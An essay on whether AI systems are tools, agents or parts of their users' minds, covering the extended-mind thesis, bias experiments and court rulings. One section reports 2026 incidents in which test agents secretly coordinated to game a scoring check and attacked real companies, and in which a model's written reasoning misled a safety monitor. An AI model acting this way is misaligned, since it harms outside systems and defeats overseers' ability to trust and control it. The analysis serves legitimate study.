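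Harari and Margaryan are partly answering different questions. One is descriptive: does the system choose its own actions over many steps? Many AI systems now do, so in the computing sense Harari is right that they are agents. The other is moral: who should answer for what the system does? Margaryan has the better of that argument, because a system's ability to choose doesn't excuse whoever gave it the choice. If a delivery company's software sends a van across a closed bridge, the software picked the route, but managers decided to let it direct the vans without a check. (Who would have to pay is a separate question, for the courts.)

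Margaryan also moves between saying that AI is a tool and saying that it should be one. The second claim needs its own defence. Her call for vigilance would make little sense if AI were a tool by nature, because nobody would have to work to keep it under control. She also warns that people can become too dependent on tools and on the logic built into them.

The word "tool" can also obscure the developer's role. People usually blame a hammer injury on whoever swung the hammer, not on its manufacturer. A developer who calls an AI system a mere tool may be inviting the public to blame the user for behaviour that the developer's training produced.

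### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins by their AI agents between July and September 2026. The incidents can help show whether "tool" or "agent" better describes such systems, and whether the systems have purposes of their own.

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hard cybersecurity test and meant each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion had first found a way to contact one another. Many had impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test, and the agents worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and the check they were trying hardest to get around didn't exist.

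In Anthropic's four cases, Claude models attacked real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it judged them more harshly, concluding that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide anything, and no goals beyond the assigned task.

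Anthropic's evidence is more consistent with models overreaching on a task than with models pursuing their own purposes. The models attacked those companies without being told to, but they did so to finish an exercise they had been given. They also responded differently to correction. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company, and in reruns it went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its surroundings were real, although in most reruns it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 kept going in reruns until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic has an interest in finding that its models have no hidden aims, so METR's own investigation, which Anthropic has agreed to, will carry more weight.

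OpenAI's case is harder to classify. An agent that cheats to get a passing score is still, in a sense, pursuing its assigned task. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help the others. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined in because they expected it to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as an organisation with a sprawling hierarchy.

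Some agents had little to lose by helping, which partly explains this self-sacrifice. Agents that recruited others for risky experiments often picked ones with little computing budget left, and in at least one case argued that the recruit had already lost its chance of a good score. That doesn't explain why a recruit would help at all, since no one had assigned it the other agents' tasks.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that training can instil goals at several levels: finishing the present task, acting in ways that led to success before, and gaining abilities useful for many tasks. On that account, helping other agents could be a habit left over from training. No user would have set that purpose, and the agents wouldn't have worked it out for themselves. METR can't confirm this, because its investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. Its three investigators had six days at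 OpenAI, which set the scope, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, calls the attack a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence. A reader suggests a simpler interpretation in the comments, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and found it useful to communicate and hide information. This explains most of what METR found, though it explains the help given to other agents least well. Neither interpretation makes the attack less serious for Hugging Face.

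Drexler argued that collusion between advanced AI systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt, but that conditions could make it easier or harder. In the incidents at OpenAI, conditions were close to ideal for collusion, because many similar agents faced a common obstacle and had a way to communicate that nobody had noticed. His claim may still hold where people design a system to prevent collusion, but it doesn't hold by default.

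All the systems involved were agents from the start, so the incidents aren't evidence that a tool would turn into an agent. The incidents do support Karnofsky's distinction between a tool and an agent in a box. Both companies had meant to confine their agents, but the confinement failed. A tool given an impossible task could have returned a wrong answer or a dangerous suggestion, but a person would have had to act on it.

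Having a person approve every step would have been very slow, though. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. A person reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need about 146 days to get through them.

Karnofsky's proposal also relied on people being able to see how a tool reached its answer. In the worst of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, though its actions were consistent with knowing that it wasn't. When Anthropic later tested a new AI monitor on the record of the incident, the monitor accepted this written reasoning and concluded that no real harm was taking place. A person who relied on a tool's explanation could make the same mistake.

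## Whether an AI system can be part of its user's mind

Karnofsky's proposal separates a program that gives advice from a person who decides whether to take it. The extended mind thesis is the strongest challenge to that separation, and to the decoupling view in general, because it implies that some objects outside the body are part of their user's mind. An AI system that did nothing without its user could still be part of that user's mind.

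Samuel Butler came close to this idea when he described machines as extra limbs. The modern argument comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in *The extended mind* (1998). (Andy Clark is not the Jack Clark who forecast automated AI research.)

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds in all. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that turning the shape on the screen should count as thinking, because we would call it thinking if a brain implant did the same job. We can't treat the screen differently just because it is outside the skull, since the argument is about whether the mind stops at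 the skull. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* calls this kind of comparison the parity principle.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. On their view, if Otto had a twin who was identical from the skin inwards but whose notebook listed 51st Street, the two would have different beliefs.

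The philosopher Brie Gertler considers the step about beliefs more contentious than the step about processes. The distinction matters for AI because a chatbot might take part in someone's thinking without storing any of their beliefs.

One objection is that outside aids are too easily "decoupled" from the person. Otto can lose his notebook, and he can't read it in the shower. Clark and Chalmers reply that brains also temporarily lose abilities during sleep or drunkenness. They argue that what matters is that the information is generally there when Otto needs it.

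### A chatbot in place of the notebook

Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, and he automatically accepts that information. He also consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Suppose Otto replaces the notebook with a chatbot on his phone. It saves the facts he tells it and searches them when he asks a question. It also answers questions about things he has never mentioned.

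| Condition | Notebook entry | Fact that Otto told the chatbot | New answer from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly used | Yes | If he rarely acts without asking | If he rarely acts without asking |
| Easily available | Yes | If the service is running and finds the right fact | If the service is running |
| Automatically accepted | Yes | Probably | Only if he doesn't check it |
| Accepted in the past | Yes | Yes | No |

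Whether the chatbot meets the first two conditions depends on Otto's habits and on the service. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Phones have since made the first two conditions much easier to meet.

The third condition, that the user accepts the information automatically, is harder for a chatbot to meet. The notebook shows Otto exactly what he wrote, but the chatbot composes a new reply each time and can get a saved fact wrong. A careful user therefore has a reason to check its replies, and anyone who checks them isn't accepting them automatically. On this account, a chatbot is least likely to be part of the minds of its most careful users.

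The chatbot's new answers fail the fourth condition, as do any conclusions about Otto that it saves without telling him. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this condition is necessary, since people may be able to acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them. But without it, a sufficiently trusting Otto would already believe whatever the chatbot would tell him about the population of Peru, even if he had never wondered about it, which seems wrong. Clark and Chalmers raise but leave open the similar question of whether a reader believes what is on a page before reading it.

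The best candidate for an extended belief is therefore a saved fact, because it is the part of the chatbot most like a notebook. The language model is more plausibly part of a cognitive process. When a writer tries out an argument on a chatbot, rejects half the reply and rewrites the rest, the exchange does some of the work the writer might otherwise do alone, much as the Tetris button does for a player.

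*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes "midtended" cognition, a category between intending something oneself and extending one's mind with an outside object. It suits the case where a writer starts a sentence, an AI finishes it, and the writer keeps the result. The writer approved the ending but didn't plan it, so it would be misleading to call it wholly the writer's idea or wholly somebody else's.

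### Being connected to a mind and being part of one

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that something can be connected to a mind without being part of it. A cyclist's balance depends on the road from moment to moment, but the road isn't part of the cyclist. Otto's notebook could likewise affect everything he does without being part of what he believes. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Andy Clark*, this objection was central to the controversy that immediately followed the paper, and Clark spent much of the next two decades answering critics and refining the conditions.

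Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook plays the same role as memory, not only that he is connected to it. Nobody would say the same of the road, so the objection is not decisive. The dispute is then about which features of memory matter. Some critics point out that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people agree on how to read them, whereas thoughts seem to have meaning without anyone interpreting them.

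This is harder to judge for a language model. If its internal states have meaning only because people interpret its output, it is in the same position as the notebook. If they have meaning of their own, the model seems more like a second thinker. Clark and Chalmers allow that another thinker could also be part of a person's mind, suggesting that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's beliefs.

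Clark and Chalmers's own argument from simplicity counts against treating either the waiter or the chatbot as part of someone's mind, though. They say we can explain Otto's walk by saying that he wanted to see the exhibition and believed the museum was on 53rd Street. Mentioning the notebook would add nothing, because it is as constant for him as memory is for Inga. But a waiter can misremember or recommend the fish, and then we have to mention the waiter to explain what the customer ate. Likewise, the more an AI system contributes of its own, the less it resembles the notebook. If Otto ends up on the wrong street because the chatbot confused two museums, we have to mention the chatbot to explain where he went.

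### A part of the mind that a company can change

Otto owns his notebook and is the only person who writes in it, whereas a company owns the model behind a chatbot and can change or withdraw it for millions of people at once.

Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe something that another person had secretly written in his notebook. They say the mere possibility of tampering doesn't disqualify the notebook as part of Otto's mind, since a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. But surgeons very rarely do that, while companies routinely update their models, so a user may get a different answer this month than last month without knowing why.

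This could mean that the chatbot is outside the user's mind, or that somebody else controls part of the user's mind, which is worse. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be morally equivalent to interfering with the person. If so, a company that deleted everything Otto had saved would injure him, not just end a service. Someone who rejects the extended mind could still want strong legal protection for those records, because Otto would be just as lost without them.

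The company can also influence how much people trust its chatbot. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises research published in *Science* in 2026 by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering replies are common across leading models. These replies increased users' trust and dependence, and could make users less willing to take responsibility or make up after a quarrel. A chatbot could therefore meet the third condition by flattering its user, even if it isn't reliable.

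Millions of people also use the same model, although each has their own saved facts. If the model were part of all their minds, we would expect them to make many of the same mistakes. Switching some of them to another company's model might not make their mistakes much less alike. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3.

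Correlated errors make it less useful to ask several advisers. If three forecasters' errors vary equally and each pair has correlation *r*, then:

variance of the average error ÷ variance of one forecaster's error = (1 + 2*r*)/3

Averaging the three forecasts cuts the variance to 47% of its original value if their correlation is 0.2, but only to 85% if it is 0.77.

Spiro also looked for AI's influence on forecasts at Metaculus, a prediction website, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The human forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts. But both could have been moving towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining influence wasn't statistically significant. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, so the result is weak evidence that AI had no influence. Metaculus forecasters are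 also unusually skilled, and were much more accurate than the models.

### Advice for people who think with AI

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Andy Clark argues that humans naturally build thinking systems that include non-biological parts, and that people should therefore rethink both the threats and the promises of AI. On this view, it makes more sense to ask which combinations of people and technology work well than whether AI leaves an unaided human mind intact, because people stopped relying on unaided minds before they had writing.

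People have long used pen and paper to think, which supports Clark's premise but doesn't show that AI will be as harmless. *The extended hollowed mind* distinguishes AI from calculators and search engines by the kind of work each takes over. A calculator carries out a procedure, while a language model can combine evidence, build an argument and evaluate it. Someone who always leaves these tasks to a model may never put in the effort needed to learn to reason well, and would then find it hard to notice when the model reasons badly.

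According to the University of Cambridge's *Don’t worry about Generative AI. It’s just part of our cyborg-like future*, Steve Watson, who studies AI and education, argues that people and generative AI are "co-evolving". He borrows from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann the idea of a system that changes according to its own internal logic. A legal system, for example, sorts actions into legal and illegal, but public outrage can gradually change where it draws the line. Watson thinks ChatGPT sorts inputs into ones that work and ones that fail. When users do something unexpected, developers adjust the system, and users then respond to the new version. In one of his examples, users wanted image generation, but it raised fears about deepfakes, so developers added restrictions. These also blocked some innocent requests, which will probably lead to more adjustments.

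Watson expects the boundary between people and machines to become less clear but thinks the two will remain distinct. He therefore rejects the idea that AI is only a tool, but does not claim that it is part of anyone's mind. His account is plausible as a description of an industry and its customers, but less so as a description of software that changes by its own logic, because developers make most of the adjustments he describes. He recommends helping teachers and learners think about how AI is changing what they do, rather than looking for general "AI solutions". He wants researchers and policymakers to track the larger patterns that result.

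In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that developers can't make AI safe just by constraining it from outside, because AI increasingly shapes the thinking of the people who are meant to supervise it. They want researchers to study each person and AI system as one unit in which each regulates the other. They base part of their case on "System 0", Chiriatti and colleagues' term for AI that influences thought before conscious thinking begins. For instance, a news feed has already narrowed someone's choices by the time they decide what to read. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that System 0 still lacks direct experimental support.

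They recommend leaving goals and value judgements to people and using AI to find patterns and explore alternatives. They also say AI systems should show their sources where possible, signal uncertainty, make it easy to compare sources, and prompt users to check when the stakes are high. Most of this is good advice, but it doesn't depend on the theory. Someone who held the decoupling view could recommend all of it, because a person who compares a chatbot's answer with other sources is treating the chatbot as one source among several.

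The theory also covers only part of AI safety. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't helping a user think, so there was no shared thinking to regulate, and only outside controls could have stopped them. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that claims based on chatbots may not apply to agents that work for long periods.

They suggest measuring how closely a person and an AI are joined by calculating the mutual information between their decisions, which is how much one party's decisions reveal about the other's. Adams and Aizawa's objection applies here too, because two doctors who trained from the same textbook may make very similar decisions without being part of each other's minds. Experiments can measure how much an AI system influences its user, but showing that the system is part of the user's mind takes a further argument.

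### How bias passes between people and AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the clearest experiments on influence. Fifty people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

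The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. Suppose the answers were random except that 53% were "more sad". A network that always predicted "more sad" would be right 53% of the time, while one that guessed at random in the same proportions would be right only 50.2% of the time (0.53² + 0.47²), so training favors the first strategy. When Glickman and Sharot used random answers with this slight bias, the network classified every set as "more sad", but when they used accurate answers with the same bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

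A new group of 50 people then did the task with the network trained on human answers. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. Other groups saw answers from people instead, or the researchers misled them about the source of the answers. The percentages below count only the answers participants gave before seeing the other answer for that set of faces.

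| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Share of "more sad" answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No significant change |

Both the AI's more biased answers and the label "AI" made people more biased. The table excludes answers that people changed after seeing the AI's, so the participants had learned to see the faces as sadder and weren't just copying the AI.

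Clark and Chalmers's third condition, that the user accepts the information automatically, can also be measured here. Participants who knew they were dealing with an AI changed their answers only 33% of the time when it disagreed with them, so they didn't accept its answers automatically in the way Otto accepts what is written in his notebook. The AI changed their judgement anyway, so a system can considerably affect how someone thinks even if it fails the test for being part of their mind.

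People may not notice this effect. In a second experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. They worked with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one, and one whose estimates were about 25 points too high. The biased algorithm raised participants' average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points, while the accurate one improved their estimates. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, these two algorithms had equal influence, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

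The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. 100 participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38% afterwards. A control group, which saw abstract patterns instead, showed no significant change.

Glickman and Sharot call this process a feedback loop, but the face experiment covered only one pass through it, from people to an AI and then to other people. They also didn't test how long the bias lasted.

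In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether people kept an AI's bias after they stopped using it, and whether warnings helped. Participants pretended to be doctors and diagnosed a made-up disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. An AI that made systematic mistakes helped them with 60 pictures, and then they judged 25 alone. In the first experiment, with 175 students, some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. These statements are equivalent, but the first made people less likely to follow bad advice and to pick up the AI's bias. A general warning also worked in a second experiment. Warnings had limits, though, because in a third experiment people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without it.

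An AI's confidence can also spread to its user. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Li and colleagues found that people became more confident in their own judgements after working with a confident AI, and stayed more confident when the AI was gone. Experience alone may not correct this. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), students who got no feedback relied on an assistant's advice as much in later trials as in earlier ones. Students who got feedback came to rely on helpful and unhelpful assistants to different degrees.

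### Whether people and AI do better together

If users and AI formed a well-integrated thinking system, we might expect the pair to do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It drew on 420 papers, nearly all of them new.

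Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If a test's standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points lower on average.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

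AI usually helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2026 figure in the bottom row comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work, so some errors may remain.

In the 2024 analysis, pairs did better than either partner alone when the person was the stronger one (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. In a bird-identification task, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In a task about fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

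If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 5% of the birds (0.19 × 0.27) and 12% of the reviews (0.45 × 0.27), so someone who always knew which of them to trust would score about 95% and 88%. The bird-watchers came fairly close to that, but the people judging reviews did worse than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when the AI is wrong. As AI improves, more tasks will be like the hotel reviews, where the AI was better than the person.

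Human–AI pairs may do better when people can learn from their mistakes. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When participants got this feedback and the AI explained its advice, pairs tended to beat the better partner (+0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero). With explanations but no feedback, pairs did worse than the better partner (−0.31). None of the studies varied only the feedback, so something else could explain the difference.

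Conversation may also help. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71%, and Llama 3.1, a much weaker model, got 39%. Chatting with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 points, and chatting with Llama by 16. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. In separate experiments, people who received written advice but couldn't discuss it did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong.

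Two partners don't necessarily share a mind just because they perform much better together. Two doctors may diagnose better together than either does alone, but they still have separate minds. Poor performance also doesn't show that something is outside a person's mind, since Inga's memory would be part of her mind even if a street map were more accurate.

Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at working out what the AI knew got more out of it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. They also suggest that users were adapting to the AI but not the reverse. This is some evidence against two-way adaptation within a conversation, though it doesn't bear on the slower changes Watson describes.

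Unlike Otto with his notebook, people who work well with a chatbot have to consider what information it has and whether it has misinterpreted them, as they would with a colleague. The finding is a correlation, so training people in this skill might not produce the same gains. But it suggests that even someone who thinks with a chatbot all day does better to treat it as a separate source that can be wrong.

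## Courts on whether an AI system is separate from its user

A judge may have to decide whether prosecutors can read what a user typed to a chatbot without waiting for philosophers to settle whether the chatbot is part of the user's mind. Courts in Canada and the United States have ruled on several such disputes, using three legal ideas that are easy to confuse.

An instrument is a thing someone uses, and what it does counts as that person's act. For example, someone who opens a gate with a stick has opened the gate. A legal agent acts for someone else, the principal, who is usually responsible for what the agent does in that role. A third party is someone outside a relationship. Telling a secret to a third party can end its legal protection, and a business can often turn a third party away even if a customer vouches for them.

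One person can have different roles for different purposes. A courier may be the sender's agent for delivering a parcel and still be an outsider to the sender's conversations with a lawyer.

### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. This was wrong, and the reply linked to an Air Canada page that contradicted it. Moffatt paid full price to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent months trying to get it.

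Moffatt then took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. To succeed in a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. An Air Canada representative had already admitted by email that the chatbot used "misleading words". But the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and it included the chatbot among them.

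In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024) rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He found this remarkable, reasoning that the chatbot was interactive but still part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

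The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary, since the airline never explained its reasoning. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been an agent, because an airline is normally responsible for what its phone staff tell customers about fares. To escape liability, Air Canada needed the chatbot to be unconnected to the airline, but the chatbot gave its advice on the airline's own website. And if the chatbot had been responsible for itself, Moffatt would have won a claim against something that had no money to pay it. This is a small example of Margaryan's worry that talk of machine agency lets the people in charge avoid responsibility.

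A post on Barry Sookman's blog, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), calls the decision an incremental development because earlier law had focused on automated tools programmed in advance. Such a tool gives answers that a person wrote or planned, while a language model generates its own. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal which kind of chatbot it used, but Rivers didn't need to know, because on his reasoning a business is responsible for the information its website gives customers, however the website produces it.

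The decision is a small-claims ruling based on little evidence, so other courts may give it little weight. It also addresses whether the chatbot was separate from the business that deployed it, not from its user. The chatbot was separate from Moffatt, the user, who was entitled to rely on it much as a customer relies on a clerk.

### Can a litigant confide in a chatbot?

American law protects people preparing for a court case in two ways. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on which witnesses to call. Unlike privilege, it can cover notes that nobody else has seen.

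Sharing a privileged communication with an outsider generally ends the privilege, but work product usually stays protected unless it goes to an opponent or somewhere an opponent is likely to get it.

On 10 February 2026, two federal judges ruled opposite ways on whether these protections apply to material that a litigant prepares with a chatbot.

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He pleaded not guilty. In 2025, when he knew he was the target of an investigation and already had lawyers, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers hadn't asked him to, but he put some of what they had told him into Claude and later gave them the results. When the FBI searched his home in November, it seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed that both protections applied to the documents.

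In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected a defendant's exchanges with Claude. He ruled at a hearing and published his reasons a week later. His first reason for rejecting attorney-client privilege was that Claude isn't a lawyer. Some commentators had argued that typing into an AI system is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. Rakoff replied that using a word processor isn't privileged in itself either. He wrote that privileges require "a trusting human relationship", which nobody can have with Claude.

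The exchanges also weren't confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy told users that the company collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used this data for training, and might disclose it to others, including government regulators. Even if some of the information had been privileged when Heppner typed it, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

Rakoff thought the last requirement, the purpose of legal advice, was a closer call. Heppner said he had used Claude in order to talk to his lawyers. But he had done so on his own initiative, so Rakoff asked whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which tells users that it can't give any. If the lawyers had told him to use it, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have functioned like a trained professional acting as the lawyers' agent. The same conversation might then have had a different legal status.

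Rakoff rejected the work product claim for a reason that had little to do with AI. He held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had neither requested the documents nor supplied the strategy in them. NDNY-FCBA's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, a New York bar association article defending the ruling, describes Heppner as waiving both attorney-client privilege and work product protection by typing privileged information into Claude. This differs slightly from Rakoff's reasoning on work product, under which the documents never had that protection and wouldn't have had it even if Heppner had written them without AI.

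In the other case, Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT. The company demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge in Michigan, refused the demand in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (Patti, 2026). He found that the company had asked too late and that the material was barely relevant, if at all. He also held that the material was protected work product. The federal work-product rule for civil cases covers what a party prepares for a lawsuit as well as what a lawyer prepares, and people who represent themselves can rely on it.

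Gilbarco argued that Warner had given up work product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that the protection is lost only through disclosure to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one. He added that AI programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background. He agreed with Warner that Gilbarco's theory would destroy the protection almost everywhere that people now draft documents.

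| | *Heppner* | *Warner* |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of case | Criminal | Civil |
| Legal help | Had lawyers, who didn't ask him to use AI | Represented herself |
| How the other side sought the material | Search warrant | Request for documents |
| Whose preparation the judge protected | Lawyers and those working for them | Parties as well as lawyers |
| Whether using the chatbot was disclosure | Yes, to an outsider | Not in a way that ended protection |
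| Result | Prosecutors could read the exchanges | Gilbarco couldn't have the material |

Above the Law's *The Heppner And Warner Rulings* (2026) questions whether the two decisions conflict, and they conflict less than their results suggest. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that Patti didn't address attorney-client privilege, which took up most of Rakoff's opinion. The two judges do differ about work product, mainly over whether it covers what people prepare without a lawyer. Warner was representing herself, so she would have had no protection if only lawyers' preparation counted.

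Rakoff and Patti seem further apart on whether a person can disclose something to a chatbot. Much of this disagreement disappears if we ask whether the person disclosed it to the company that runs the chatbot. Heppner's text went to Anthropic, an outsider with a stated right to keep it and pass it on, so Rakoff could have reached the same result without calling Claude a third party. Patti could have accepted that a company received Warner's text and still protected it, because that company wasn't Warner's opponent. Patti's test would have been harder for Heppner to pass, since Heppner's opponent was the government and Anthropic's policy allowed disclosure to government authorities, although allowing disclosure doesn't make it likely.

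The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists questions that *Heppner* left open, including what would happen with a non-public AI tool or a different privacy policy. If Heppner had run a model offline on his own laptop, no company would have received his text, and his reports would have looked much more like private notes for a lawyer, which Rakoff treated as a different case. That model would be just as separate from Heppner as Claude was, so confidentiality depended on who ran the software rather than on how separate it was from his own thinking.

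Patti also adopted Warner's description of the material as her thought process, which sounds like Clark and Chalmers's claim that a notebook can be part of a mind. Courts don't need to accept that claim to protect the material. The law already protects a litigant's handwritten notes because they reveal what the litigant thinks, without treating the paper as part of the litigant.

### Who is shopping when an AI agent visits Amazon?

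Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, describes what happens when a customer asks the Assistant to, say, find a kettle on Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the customer's browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which analyse it and return an instruction, such as which link to follow. The browser, running on the customer's computer, then contacts Amazon. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly.

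Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't welcome in its store. Perplexity chose not to have the browser send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and under a similar California law. The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

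The precedent of *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) favoured Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, in that case, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a website can shut out another company even if users have willingly given that company their passwords. On this view, a customer can't authorise Perplexity to enter Amazon's store. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity replied that the only relevant access was by Comet's users, who were visiting Amazon with a better browser.

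In Amazon's case against Perplexity, district judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence in March 2026 that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports. She ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit appeals court put her order on hold about a week later and cancelled it on 4 August.

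According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the appeal judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person". The law punishes "whoever" gains access, and that word doesn't cover software. It can cover Perplexity, because the statutory definition the judges cited includes companies. The judges ruled out Perplexity because of Comet's design. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions didn't amount to entering Amazon's computers, and only the customer's browser entered them.

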